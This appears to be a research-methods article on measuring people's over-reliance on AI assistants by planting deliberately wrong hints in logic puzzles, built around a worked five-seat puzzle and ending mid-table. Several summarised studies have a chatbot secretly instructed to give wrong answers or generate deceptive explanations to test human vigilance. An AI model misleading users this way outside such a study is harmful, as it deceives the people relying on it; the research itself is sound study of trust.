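# How to measure over-reliance on AI assistants with deliberately wrong hints in logic puzzles

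## What the experiment measures, and a puzzle to show it

Over-reliance on an AI assistant, in the everyday sense, means following its advice when the advice is wrong. To measure it in a laboratory, researchers often make the advice wrong themselves. They give people an AI helper and problems with known solutions, and they make the helper wrong on some problems and right on the others. A comparison group, the no-hint control, works on the same problems without help. If people were randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with the helper made more errors than the control group on the problems where it was wrong, then the wrong advice caused the extra errors.

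In the logic-puzzle version, the helper gives hints. A hint is advice about one step towards a solution, such as where one person sits, whereas final-answer advice states the whole solution. A faulty hint is one the researchers have deliberately made wrong. Few published studies appear to combine deductive puzzles, step-level hints and deliberate faults, so much of the evidence comes from similar experiments, especially those with wrong final answers.

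### The seating puzzle

Anna, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve fill seats 1 to 5, numbered from left to right. There are five clues.

1. Ben is immediately to the right of Anna.
2. Cara is somewhere to the left of Anna.
3. Dan is at an end.
4. Eve is not next to Cara.
5. Eve is somewhere to the left of Dan.

Dan is the easiest to place. Clue 3 puts him in seat 1 or seat 5, and clue 5 rules out seat 1, because Eve would have nowhere to sit on his left. So Dan has seat 5. Clue 1 ties Anna and Ben together as a pair, and clue 2 puts Cara somewhere before the pair. Eve can then go before Cara, between Cara and the pair, or after the pair, which gives exactly three orders:

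- Eve-Cara-Anna-Ben-Dan
- Cara-Eve-Anna-Ben-Dan
- Cara-Anna-Ben-Eve-Dan

All three satisfy every clue except possibly clue 4. Eve sits beside Cara in the first two, so clue 4 rules them out, and the only solution is Cara-Anna-Ben-Eve-Dan.

Suppose the assistant offers the hint "Eve sits in seat 1". The hint is false, but it fits clue 5 and doesn't visibly break clue 4, since Cara has no seat yet. To see that it is false, a participant has to work out the other seats. With Eve in seat 1 and Dan in seat 5, clues 1 and 2 force the order Cara, Anna, Ben in the middle seats, which puts Cara beside Eve and breaks clue 4. Someone who accepts the hint and forgets clue 4 will write Eve-Cara-Anna-Ben-Dan. This is a hint-consistent wrong answer, meaning a wrong solution that includes the false hint.

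*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used puzzles of this kind to study learning rather than over-reliance on AI. Participants arranged six objects under constraints. They worked without AI in the first and last phases and could request its help in the middle phase. The number of points deducted for help depended on their group.

### Why plant the errors

Planting wrong hints gives a researcher more control than waiting for a chatbot to make its own mistakes. With natural mistakes, nobody knows beforehand which hints will be wrong, different participants see different mistakes, and the mistakes may fall mostly on hard puzzles, where people would do badly anyway. A researcher who plants the mistakes can show everyone the same wrong hint, or randomly assign each participant the right or wrong hint on each puzzle. The researcher also knows where the error is. In the seating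 puzzle, checking Cara's seat against clue 4 reveals it, so the researcher can look for signs that the participant went back to that clue. The drawback is that an invented mistake may not resemble the ones real assistants make.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used the basic design with final-answer advice. In their first study, 359 people answered seven items adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Of these, 121 had no AI, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot built into the survey as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each item, with a short rationale either way. People without AI got 45.8% of the items right. People with the chatbot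 got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% right when it was set to give the wrong one.

People got 68.5% of the items wrong when the AI's advice was faulty, compared with 54.2% for unaided people. The faulty advice accounts for the difference of about 14 points, and the rest reflects the difficulty of the items. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, also shows why this baseline is needed. It defined over-reliance as being wrong on questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, and it reported an "over-reliance" rate even for a control group that saw no suggestions. That rate was significantly lower than the rate for people who saw suggestions, but it can only reflect how often people miss those questions unprompted, so it needs to be subtracted to measure over-reliance.

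### Where the design comes from

The experiment builds partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the first descriptions of this bias to studies of human factors in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, explains that the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, covers omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong instruction. A faulty hint can lead to a commission error. An assistant that stayed silent while a participant broke clue 4 would test for omission errors.

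Medical researchers used most of this design some years ago. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) compared prescribing with correct computer alerts, with incorrect alerts and with no alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. Wrong advice can mislead experts too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

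The other source of the design is psychological research on advice between people, particularly the judge-advisor system. A "judge" forms an answer, hears an advisor's opinion, and then gives a final answer. In the two-stage design, an AI replaces the human advisor, so the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes this arrangement, which is now close to standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found a sequence of this type in 20 of them. The first answer is useful because it records what the person could do without the advice, though how much that matters depends on how over-reliance is defined.

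### Two definitions that disagree

Researchers commonly define over-reliance as following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, connect the two to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between the misuse and disuse of automation. The common definition is easy to apply because it only requires counting. For example, *Tailored to you* (2026) asked people for alternative uses of a paperclip and offered them AI suggestions, without telling them that ten were impossible. It measured each participant's over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions in their final list.

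Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, want something stricter. For them a person over-relies when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they would have solved better alone. They object that many existing measures, including counts of accepted errors, never compare how people do with the AI and without it. (The drills of their title are exercises that plant mistakes in the AI advice people get at work.)

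The two definitions can give different results on the seating puzzle. Suppose a participant first works alone, overlooks clue 4 and writes Cara-Eve-Anna-Ben-Dan. The participant then sees the hint "Eve sits in seat 1" and changes the answer to Eve-Cara-Anna-Ben-Dan. The common definition counts this as over-reliance because the participant followed a wrong hint, but the stricter one doesn't because the first answer was already wrong. If the participant had started with the correct order and given it up for the hint, both definitions would count it as over-reliance.

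Researchers disagree about this. Raees and Papangelis tabulate how different schools classify each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. When all three are wrong, what they call the traditional view counts over-reliance, while the "appropriateness" view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts nothing. Ten of the 22 studies in the review take the traditional view and ten the appropriateness view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also takes the appropriateness view. When its AI is wrong, it credits people with correct self-reliance only if their first decision was right and they kept it. So the participant in the example would count as over-relying in some papers and be left out of the score in others.

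When a puzzle has many possible answers, the researcher also has to look at which wrong answer a person gave. Five people can sit in 120 orders, 119 of them wrong. A table that records only "right" or "wrong" would put our participant in the same row as someone who saw the hint, ignored it and kept the wrong order Cara-Eve-Anna-Ben-Dan. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a related problem. When a person and the AI are both wrong on a question with many options, in most cases the person will have picked a different wrong answer, and the usual definition then counts this as properly rejecting the advice.

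Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough estimate of how far the two definitions differ in practice. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the faulty trials and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all faulty trials. Accuracy fell by only 14 points. If the faulty advice rarely helped anyone, then only about a third of the followed errors replaced an answer that would have been correct. That makes sense, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to give unaided. But a difference between groups can't show which participants would have succeeded alone. Identifying them requires each participant's own first answer, and even this is a stand-in for what they would have written with more time and no hint.

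Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that if a person's own answer already matches the AI's, one can't tell whether they relied on it. This applies to both definitions. They therefore define reliance only over cases where the two answers differ. On their account, people over-rely when they side with the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would, so not every accepted error counts as over-reliance. Fok and Weld argue similarly that if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong.

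This objection is strongest when people cannot check the advice, as when they predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested. It is weaker for a logic puzzle, because the participant can see all the clues needed to settle whether Eve can sit in seat 1. But it still has some force. Checking takes time, and someone who has found nine hints correct has some reason to accept the tenth without checking. Following a faulty hint therefore shows that the participant missed an error, not necessarily that they were foolish.

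### Trust, skepticism and verification

Trust is an attitude towards the assistant, and reliance is acting on its advice. The two often go together. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the faulty answers. But Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they don't much trust, and Ibrahim and colleagues add that the wish to save time or effort also affects what people do. A participant with thirty seconds left might think poorly of the assistant and still put Eve in seat 1. Trust calibration is a third concept. It describes how closely a person's trust matches how often, and on which puzzles, the hints are right.

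Reliance is also only the last step in responding to a hint. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides the process into three constructs. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which in a puzzle means the clues. A person can check the clues and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision. None of these guarantees the next. A person can doubt a hint and still follow it, or reject it without finding the error.

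Their review covers conversational AI that people use to get a task done, such as finding a product or medical information, so most of its evidence comes from tasks unlike logic puzzles. Its main criticism, which still applies here, is that nearly all the studies measure reliance but few measure the steps before it, even when the researchers were trying to change those steps. The review's table lists 18 studies, all marked as measuring reliance. Six are also marked for verification and two for skepticism, which leaves ten with reliance alone. Those ten include the two studies most similar to the seating puzzle, one on mazes and one that used logical-reasoning problems from a law school admission test.

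The gap matters because participants can give the same final answer for different reasons. One participant writes Eve-Cara-Anna-Ben-Dan because they never considered that the hint could be wrong. Another doubts the hint but doesn't act on that doubt. A third checks the hint, but only against clue 5, which it satisfies. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes might help the first participant, but it would do little for the third, who was already checking and needed to check one more clue.

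## Choosing the puzzles

Each puzzle in an experiment with faulty hints should have exactly one solution, provable from the clues alone. It should require no specialist knowledge and be difficult enough that only some people can solve it without help. The solution should consist of steps, so that a hint can give one step without revealing the rest.

The seating puzzle shows why a single solution matters. Without clue 4, it has three solutions, and in one of them Eve sits in seat 1. The "faulty" hint would then fit a valid solution, so a participant who followed it would have made no mistake. A computer can rule this out by checking all 120 seating orders. Puzzles from published collections need the same check. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) tested a puzzle-solving program on puzzles taken almost entirely from one website. Of the 77 puzzles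 initially collected, eight were discarded as defective, including one with a clue about a label that did not exist in the puzzle. Six of the remaining puzzles had a single solution only if the solver also used information from the opening story.

The unaided success rate matters because, on the stricter definition, people over-rely only if they would have done better alone. If 20% of people can solve a puzzle without help, a faulty hint can lower the rate by at most 20 points. If 98% can, most will find the answer themselves before the hint can influence them much.

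Participants who guess may match the faulty hint by chance, but this is a smaller worry. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes with four exits because someone guessing between two answers will agree with a wrong AI half the time. With four exits, this falls to 25%. In the seating puzzle, 24 of the 120 orders have Eve in seat 1, so a random order matches the faulty hint one time in five, the same rate as if participants were asked only where Eve sits. Asking for the full order is still better because it also shows where the participant seated everyone else.

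### Five kinds of puzzle

Besides ordering puzzles and mazes, researchers can use cognitive reflection items, logic questions from the LSAT (the American law-school admission test) and matrix puzzles, in which people pick the shape that completes a patterned grid.

| Puzzle | One provable answer? | Success without help | What a hint could cover | Do participants know it already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
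| Ordering puzzle | Yes, and a computer can confirm it | Adjustable through the objects and clues | One position or one deduction | Many know the format, but new items are easy to make |
| Cognitive reflection item | Yes | 45.8% in Shaw and Nave's first study | Very little, as most take a step or two | Often, for the original items |
| LSAT logic question | One official answer, which can depend on close reading | Varies by question | One inference, or one option to rule out | Likely for people who prepared for the test |
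| Maze | Yes | 83.5% in the pilots of Vasconcelos and colleagues | One stretch of the route | New items are easy to make |
| Matrix puzzle | One intended answer, if people infer the intended rule | Adjustable through the number of rules | One rule, such as how a shape changes along a row | Many know the format from intelligence tests |

None of these puzzles needs expert knowledge, but cognitive reflection items need some arithmetic. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, cite correlations of 0.31 to 0.51 between scores on the original test and numerical ability. A participant may therefore accept a wrong answer to such an item because of weak arithmetic rather than over-reliance on the assistant.

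The bigger problem with the original items is that many people have already seen them. Thomson and Oppenheimer surveyed 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 72% said they had seen at least one of the three questions before. Those workers got an average of 1.90 of the three right, and the others got 1.29. In a second survey, the share was 62.6% in a batch open to workers without the site's "Masters" certificate and 94.0% in a batch that required it. For four newer questions of the same type, the shares were 17.2% and 29.0%. The survey also included decoy questions that nobody could have seen, and at most 2% of either batch claimed to know one, so people weren't just saying yes to everything.

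These surveys are ten years old and come from one website, so researchers can't assume the same rate in a present-day sample. Exposure may not have caused the gap in scores either, since people who take a lot of studies may differ in other ways. But Thomson and Oppenheimer cite earlier work by Chandler and colleagues, who found that more experienced workers scored higher on the original items but not on new ones of the same kind, which looks like an effect of practice. In an over-reliance experiment, a participant who remembers the right answer will reject a wrong hint without checking anything, and the researcher will mistake this for vigilance.

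Shaw and Nave could use these short items because their chatbot gave whole answers. Hints are harder, because there's hardly any way to give one step of a two-step problem without giving the answer. LSAT questions leave more room for hints, and Bo and colleagues used them in one of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues list, but writing new ones that have a single defensible answer is slow.

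Ordering puzzles suit step-level hints best. A researcher can change the names, objects and clues, then use a program to confirm that the puzzle still has exactly one solution. Difficulty is harder to control. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of tests for language models, includes puzzles of the related "zebra" type, in which the solver matches several properties to several people. The two best models did better on large puzzles without distracting clues than on smaller puzzles that had them. People may respond differently, but the number of objects is not a safe guide to difficulty.

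People get better with practice even when every puzzle is new. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who never used the AI placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute in the first phase and 3.86 in the last, within a session of about an hour. The same puzzle may be easier late in a session than at the start, so each participant should get the puzzles in a different random order.

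### The cost of checking a hint

The effort needed to check a hint, relative to solving the puzzle without it, depends on the hint as much as on the puzzle. A participant can reject the assistant's claim that Dan sits in seat 1 just by reading clue 5, but rejecting "Eve sits in seat 1" takes nearly as much work as solving the puzzle.

A complete wrong answer can be easier to check than a single wrong step. Given the order Eve-Cara-Anna-Ben-Dan, the participant only has to check it against each clue until they reach clue 4, which it breaks. People might therefore catch wrong final answers much more often than wrong hints on the same puzzle, and results from final-answer advice may not carry over to hints.

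The time it takes to check a hint, relative to solving the puzzle, changes what the experiment measures. If a check takes five seconds, people who follow a faulty hint mostly didn't look. If it takes as long as solving the puzzle, some of them may have tried to check and failed, or decided that it wasn't worth the time. Experiments that measure vigilance should therefore use errors that are quick to find. To study how people trade effort against accuracy, the checking time should vary from puzzle to puzzle.

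Vasconcelos and colleagues built their study on this idea. In their account, people weigh relying on the AI, which takes no effort but is sometimes wrong, against engaging with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the AI's answer. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations from an AI did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. With a reading-comprehension question, for example, one has to read the passage either way. They predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance when the task is hard to solve and the explanation makes the answer easy to check.

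### The maze experiments

Their participants saw a maze with four exits and had to find the one that the starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's supposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. The AI gave advice on the final answer, sometimes with an explanation, rather than on a single step.

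Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they were right. The researchers removed this feedback in the test phase so that participants' opinions of the AI wouldn't shift. They set the AI's accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilots, so that neither the AI nor the participant was obviously the one to trust.

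The first study had 340 participants. Half of them did easy and medium mazes, with 30 test trials. Exactly six of those trials, at random positions, had a wrong suggestion. The other half did only hard mazes, which took longer, so they got 15 trials. At 80% accuracy, that means three wrong suggestions.

Among people who saw only suggestions, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted route made no detectable difference on easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted. They had expected it to help on medium mazes but found no clear evidence that it did. A modest benefit remains possible, because the 95% interval for the effect only just included zero (−0.3 to 2.1 on the scale of their statistical model). On hard mazes, the route clearly reduced over-reliance (95% interval 0.9 to 2.8). In an exploratory analysis, it also raised overall accuracy on hard mazes.

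The second study made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people got the route in words ("left, up, right...") beside the maze. They followed wrong suggestions more often than people with the highlighted route, on both medium and hard mazes, and did no better than people who had no explanation. The comparison group came from the first study, though, so people were not randomly assigned to the two formats.

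In the third study, the researchers made errors very easy to spot by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. In hard mazes, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so this result is based on about 45 decisions.

The fourth study changed the reward instead. On hard mazes, 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents. The fifth study, with 76 people, measured how many credits an explanation was worth to participants. They chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and earning fewer for one with an explanation, and the smaller offer moved up or down with their choices until it settled. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on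 easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice. The blue line is weak evidence for that, since a bright colour might catch the eye of someone who wasn't choosing strategically. The bonus result is stronger evidence, because the same people did the same kind of maze and only the pay changed. In a puzzle experiment, difficulty, the form of the hint and the bonus can each change the over-reliance rate, so a researcher who wants to study one should hold the others fixed. A change in the rate also doesn't necessarily mean that people's trust has changed. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study in which two of every participant's three chatbot responses broke a single constraint, cites earlier evidence that features of a task can alter reliance while reported trust stays the same.

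### When suggestions help on harder material

Mazes are more clearly defined than most tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistance on questions from eight sources, including long reading passages, graduate-level science, logic problems and transcripts in which an AI might be behaving deceptively. The errors were natural mistakes by GPT-5-mini rather than planted ones. In one condition, used only for questions where the model had low confidence, participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

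On the 46 test questions the model got right, its suggestions raised human accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which is a strange label if the comparison is with unaided people, because the wrong suggestions did not produce extra errors on average. But unaided people answered fewer than 20% of those questions correctly, so bad advice could not lower accuracy much. The same kind of questions with an unaided success rate of 60% might have given a quite different result.

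They then read through the questions to see where suggestions had helped, and again explained the results by how much effort checking took. Suggestions helped when they made the right answer easier to confirm, for instance by pointing to one thing to look for in a long text. Suggestions that were nearly right also did little harm, including on some structured logic puzzles, because people could see what was wrong and fix it. Suggestions hurt on tedious questions, such as deeply nested true-or-false expressions, which a careful person can work out alone but would rather not, because people could skip the work by accepting a wrong suggestion. In some cases people ignored a correct answer that appeared second on the list, apparently because they had settled on the first.

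This fits the maze results but is much weaker evidence. The researchers sorted the questions into four groups after seeing the outcomes, each group had 15 to 24 questions, and they did not measure how long checking took.

### A platform that already exists

Two studies from the University of California, Irvine, offer nearly everything a hint experiment needs. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* uses six-object puzzles in which five constraints leave only one of the 720 possible orders, and each request for help reveals the position of one randomly chosen object. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier version that let people ask for help once per puzzle and revealed either one position or three.

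The hints in both studies were always correct, so the experiments measure skill and help-seeking but provide no evidence about whether people detect errors. Wu and colleagues kept the hints correct on purpose, because early errors would have changed what people believed about the AI and made it harder to compare small and large hints. The main results of both studies concern what happens once the help is gone. In the earlier study, heavy users of the AI later placed 4.15 of six objects correctly without it, while people of similar initial ability who had never asked for help placed 4.99. Both studies also recorded the share of time people spent working alone.

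The puzzles seem to be about the right difficulty. In the later study, people without AI took an average of 92 seconds per puzzle in the final phase. In the earlier study, two comparison groups who had not used the AI averaged 4.6 and 5.0 correct positions out of six in that phase, which leaves some room for a faulty hint to lower scores. These averages count correct positions, so they don't show how many puzzles people solved completely.

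Several features of the program would have to change before its hints could include deliberate errors. After a first attempt, participants learn how many objects are in the right place and may try again. In the seating puzzle, someone who followed the faulty hint to Eve-Cara-Anna-Ben-Dan would learn that only one person was in the right seat, a strong sign of an error. The program also shows the correct solution after every puzzle, so participants would find out about each faulty hint. Both kinds of feedback make sense for a study of learning, but here they would help participants detect errors without checking the hints themselves.

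The objects also have visual marks that correlate with their positions, such as a horizontal line on objects that tend to go fourth. A participant who noticed the pattern could reject a faulty hint without looking at any clues. Choosing the object at random is also a problem because some positions are much easier to check than others, so each puzzle should have its hint fixed in advance. Finally, participants lose points for asking for help, and 30 of the 90 people in the earlier study who could ask never did, so they would not have seen any planted errors.

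### Piloting the puzzles

Before adding wrong hints, the researcher should run a pilot to find out how people do on each puzzle without hints. The pilot participants should come from the same population as the main sample, because error rates can differ between groups. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI's label was wrong and came without reasoning, people recruited through the research site Prolific were wrong 75.5% of the time and tutors 66.0%. Time limits, pay and screen layout should also match the main study. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in their pilots that even a progress bar or a name for the AI affected the results.

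Participants should start with a few practice puzzles that don't count, since people in the maze pilots behaved erratically until they were used to the task. Each person then solves a random selection of puzzles in random order. For every puzzle, the researcher records the time taken and the complete answer, right or wrong. At the end, participants say which puzzles they had seen before the study. The list includes some newly written decoys to identify people who claim to recognize puzzles they can't have seen.

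Vasconcelos and colleagues had six people try each maze. They dropped easy mazes that anyone got wrong, and medium or hard ones that everyone got right. Six people can show that a puzzle is extremely easy or hard, but they are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If 83.5% of people can solve a maze, all six will solve it about a third of the time. With 50 people per puzzle, an observed rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is precise enough for choosing puzzles.

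The following rules would work for ordering puzzles. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and the researcher should write them down before seeing the data.

- Drop any puzzle that does not have exactly one solution according to an exhaustive computer search. This comes before the pilot.
- Drop puzzles that more than 80% or fewer than 40% of people solve unaided.
- Drop puzzles on which more than one person in ten runs out of time.
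- Replace puzzles that more than one person in ten recognises, unless the decoys get as many claims.

The wrong answers people give without a hint should have their own table. For the seating puzzle, it would show how many people put Eve in seat 1, how many wrote Cara-Eve-Anna-Ben-Dan, and how many made some other mistake. If 5% put Eve in seat 1 without a hint and 30% do so after the faulty hint, the hint probably accounts for most of the 30%. If 25% do so without a hint, the error is believable enough to use in one, but the experiment will need more people to show that the hint made the error more common.

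Researchers can measure directly how hard the hints are to check by showing the same puzzles to a second small group, who answer only whether a given claim, such as "Eve sits in seat 1", is true. For each hint, dividing this group's median time by the median solving time gives a rough ratio of checking time to solving time. The group's error rate shows how often people miss the fault even when asked to look for it.

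The pilot figures can't replace a no-hint control in the main study. A puzzle that fell just under the 80% limit may have done so because the pilot sample happened to do worse than usual, and its success rate will tend to be higher when it is tested again.

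## Writing wrong hints that look right

A faulty hint should be provably wrong, but it should look like a correct hint until the participant checks it against the clues. If it looks odd, participants will reject it without checking, and the researcher will overestimate how careful they are. If hardly anyone could find the error, following the hint mostly shows that the puzzle was hard.

Researchers can get plausible wrong hints by collecting mistakes that a model makes without being told to, instructing a model to be wrong, or writing the errors by hand.

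### Where the errors come from

Unprompted mistakes are the most realistic, but current models may not make enough of them on small puzzles. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from a hobbyist website, including riddles, ciphers and logic problems. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 74.8% of them. On puzzles tagged "logical-deduction", six of the nine models scored between 60% and 94%. But hobbyists wrote these puzzles to challenge one another. The seating puzzle, with five seats and five clues, is probably far easier, so a researcher could wait a long time for a leading model to get it wrong. A weaker model would make more mistakes (Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 28.3% of the set), but they may not resemble those of the assistants people use.

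Models' unprompted mistakes also tend to fall on the same puzzles. When GPT-6.1 Sol failed a puzzle, Claude Opus 5.5 failed it 73% of the time, compared with 28% overall. Combining mistakes from several models would therefore produce many errors on a few hard puzzles. A live model's answers can also change between runs. When Sharma and colleagues ran two models twice on 215 puzzles with identical prompts, each model switched from right to wrong on 9 to 13 puzzles and from wrong to right on another 9 to 13.

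A model can supply wrong hints if instructed to. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) needed right and wrong answers to factual questions, each with an explanation. They asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, using the same wording whether the answer was right or wrong. The explanations had a similar structure either way, and they resembled what ChatGPT wrote when asked only the question. However, 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Someone has to read every explanation to catch cases like this.

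Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, filtered their explanations more heavily. They had GPT-3, an early language model, generate five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 news headlines by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...". They ranked the explanations automatically, checked the facts and logic themselves, and discarded explanations until 28 headlines remained, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. They did the same for 28 trivia statements.

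Even this didn't catch everything. One of their printed examples is the statement "The black box in a plane is black", marked as true. The "deceptive" explanation beside it gives the colour as bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so a participant who believed this explanation would be right, but the scoring would count the change of mind as a successful deception.

*Tailored to you* had a similar problem with errors that were meant to be recognisable. Its assistant mixed the ten impossible paperclip uses with ten plausible ones. Participants expected ten cents for each plausible use they submitted, up to twenty, and another two dollars if all twenty were plausible, so they had a reason to screen the list. Some of the impossible uses are clearly bad, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. But the list also includes weighing down paper, which a paperclip can do if the sheet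 is light, and replacing a compass needle, which it can do if magnetised. The researchers tested whether an automatic rater could match people's answers to the list, and it miscounted in only 2 of 1,000 trials, but this didn't test whether the items were impossible.

Deductive puzzles have a big advantage because the program that checks each one for a single solution can also prove that a hint is false. It lists every order in which the hint holds and shows which clues each order breaks. A person still has to read the reason that comes with the hint.

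Writing errors by hand gives the most control but is the least realistic method. One remedy is to use the wrong answers that people gave without hints in the pilot. Shaw and Nave could do something similar because their items already came with tempting wrong answers. Another remedy is to edit correct explanations by rule. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a model write a sound explanation, found a sentence that its conclusion depended on, and changed the explanation at one point, with only small repairs to the wording elsewhere.

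Editing correct hints is probably the best way to write wrong ones for logic puzzles. The researcher writes a correct hint for a particular step, changes one part of its reasoning, and uses a program to confirm that the result is false. The two versions then differ mainly in the error. However, each edited hint contains only one mistake, while real assistants often make several at once.

### An obvious fault and a subtle one

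At the start of the seating puzzle, the assistant could offer the hint "Dan takes seat 1, because he has to sit at an end." Clue 3 does put Dan at an end, but that could also be seat 5, and clue 5 alone rules out seat 1.

A subtler fault comes one step later, when Dan is in seat 5: "Anna and Ben take seats 3 and 4, because Cara and Eve both have to sit before them." The part about Cara is true, because clue 2 puts her before Anna, but no clue puts Eve before Anna. Eve appears only in clue 4, which keeps her away from Cara, and clue 5, which puts her left of Dan.

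If the reason were true, the conclusion would follow, because Cara and Eve would need the first two seats. That gives two possible orders:

- Cara-Eve-Anna-Ben-Dan
- Eve-Cara-Anna-Ben-Dan

Both satisfy clues 1, 2, 3 and 5 but break clue 4, because Cara and Eve sit side by side. A participant can find the error by noticing that no clue puts Eve before Anna, or by completing the order and checking it against clue 4.

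The matching correct hint is "Anna and Ben take seats 2 and 3, because Eve cannot sit next to Cara and so has to come after them." Dan is in seat 5, and Cara sits somewhere before Anna. If Eve also sat before Anna and Ben, she and Cara would be next to each other in seats 1 and 2. So Eve has to take seat 4, which leaves seats 2 and 3 for Anna and Ben. This hint covers the same people at the same point in the puzzle as the wrong one, so the researcher can randomly assign each participant one version or the other.

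The correct hint still leaves only one possible order, while the faulty one leaves the order of Cara and Eve undecided. A participant trying to decide who goes first may check clue 4, the only clue that mentions both, and find that neither order works. The hint from the first section, "Eve sits in seat 1", avoids this problem. With Dan in seat 5, it leads to a single order, so nothing prompts the participant to go back to clue 4.

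The Anna-and-Ben hint is still usable, because it gives a careful participant a fair chance to find the error while finishing the puzzle. But if all the faulty hints in a study and none of the correct ones left more than one possible order, participants could learn to tell them apart that way. To prevent this, the researcher can use a program to count the orders each hint leaves and balance that number across the correct and faulty hints.

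### Classifying the faults

Labeling each hint by the error in its reasoning helps a study avoid testing twenty versions of the same mistake. The assistant can misread a clue, draw an invalid conclusion from true premises, or leave out an important step or clue.

Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, developed a more detailed scheme for marking language models' solutions. Their results are useful only as history, since the best model in April 2024 solved 5.1% of their puzzles, but the scheme works just as well for labelling hints. They divided 150 model solutions into sentences, identified the premise and conclusion in each, and marked each part as right or wrong. This gives four codes (RR, RW, WR and WW), with the premise first. A fifth code, NC, covers sentences that draw no conclusion, such as one that only repeats a clue.

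Nine sub-categories then describe the cause of an error. Six cover wrong premises. A premise taken from the clues can be invented or distorted, lack necessary information, or be an assumption. A premise derived during the solution can repeat an earlier error, lack necessary information, or rest on a wrong assumption. The other three sub-categories cover wrong conclusions, which can come from faulty reasoning, a wrong premise, or a failure to eliminate options correctly.

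The table applies the main codes to hints for the seating puzzle.

| Hint | Code | What goes wrong | How to find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dan takes seat 1, because he has to sit at an end." | RW | The conclusion doesn't follow from clue 3 | Read clue 5 |
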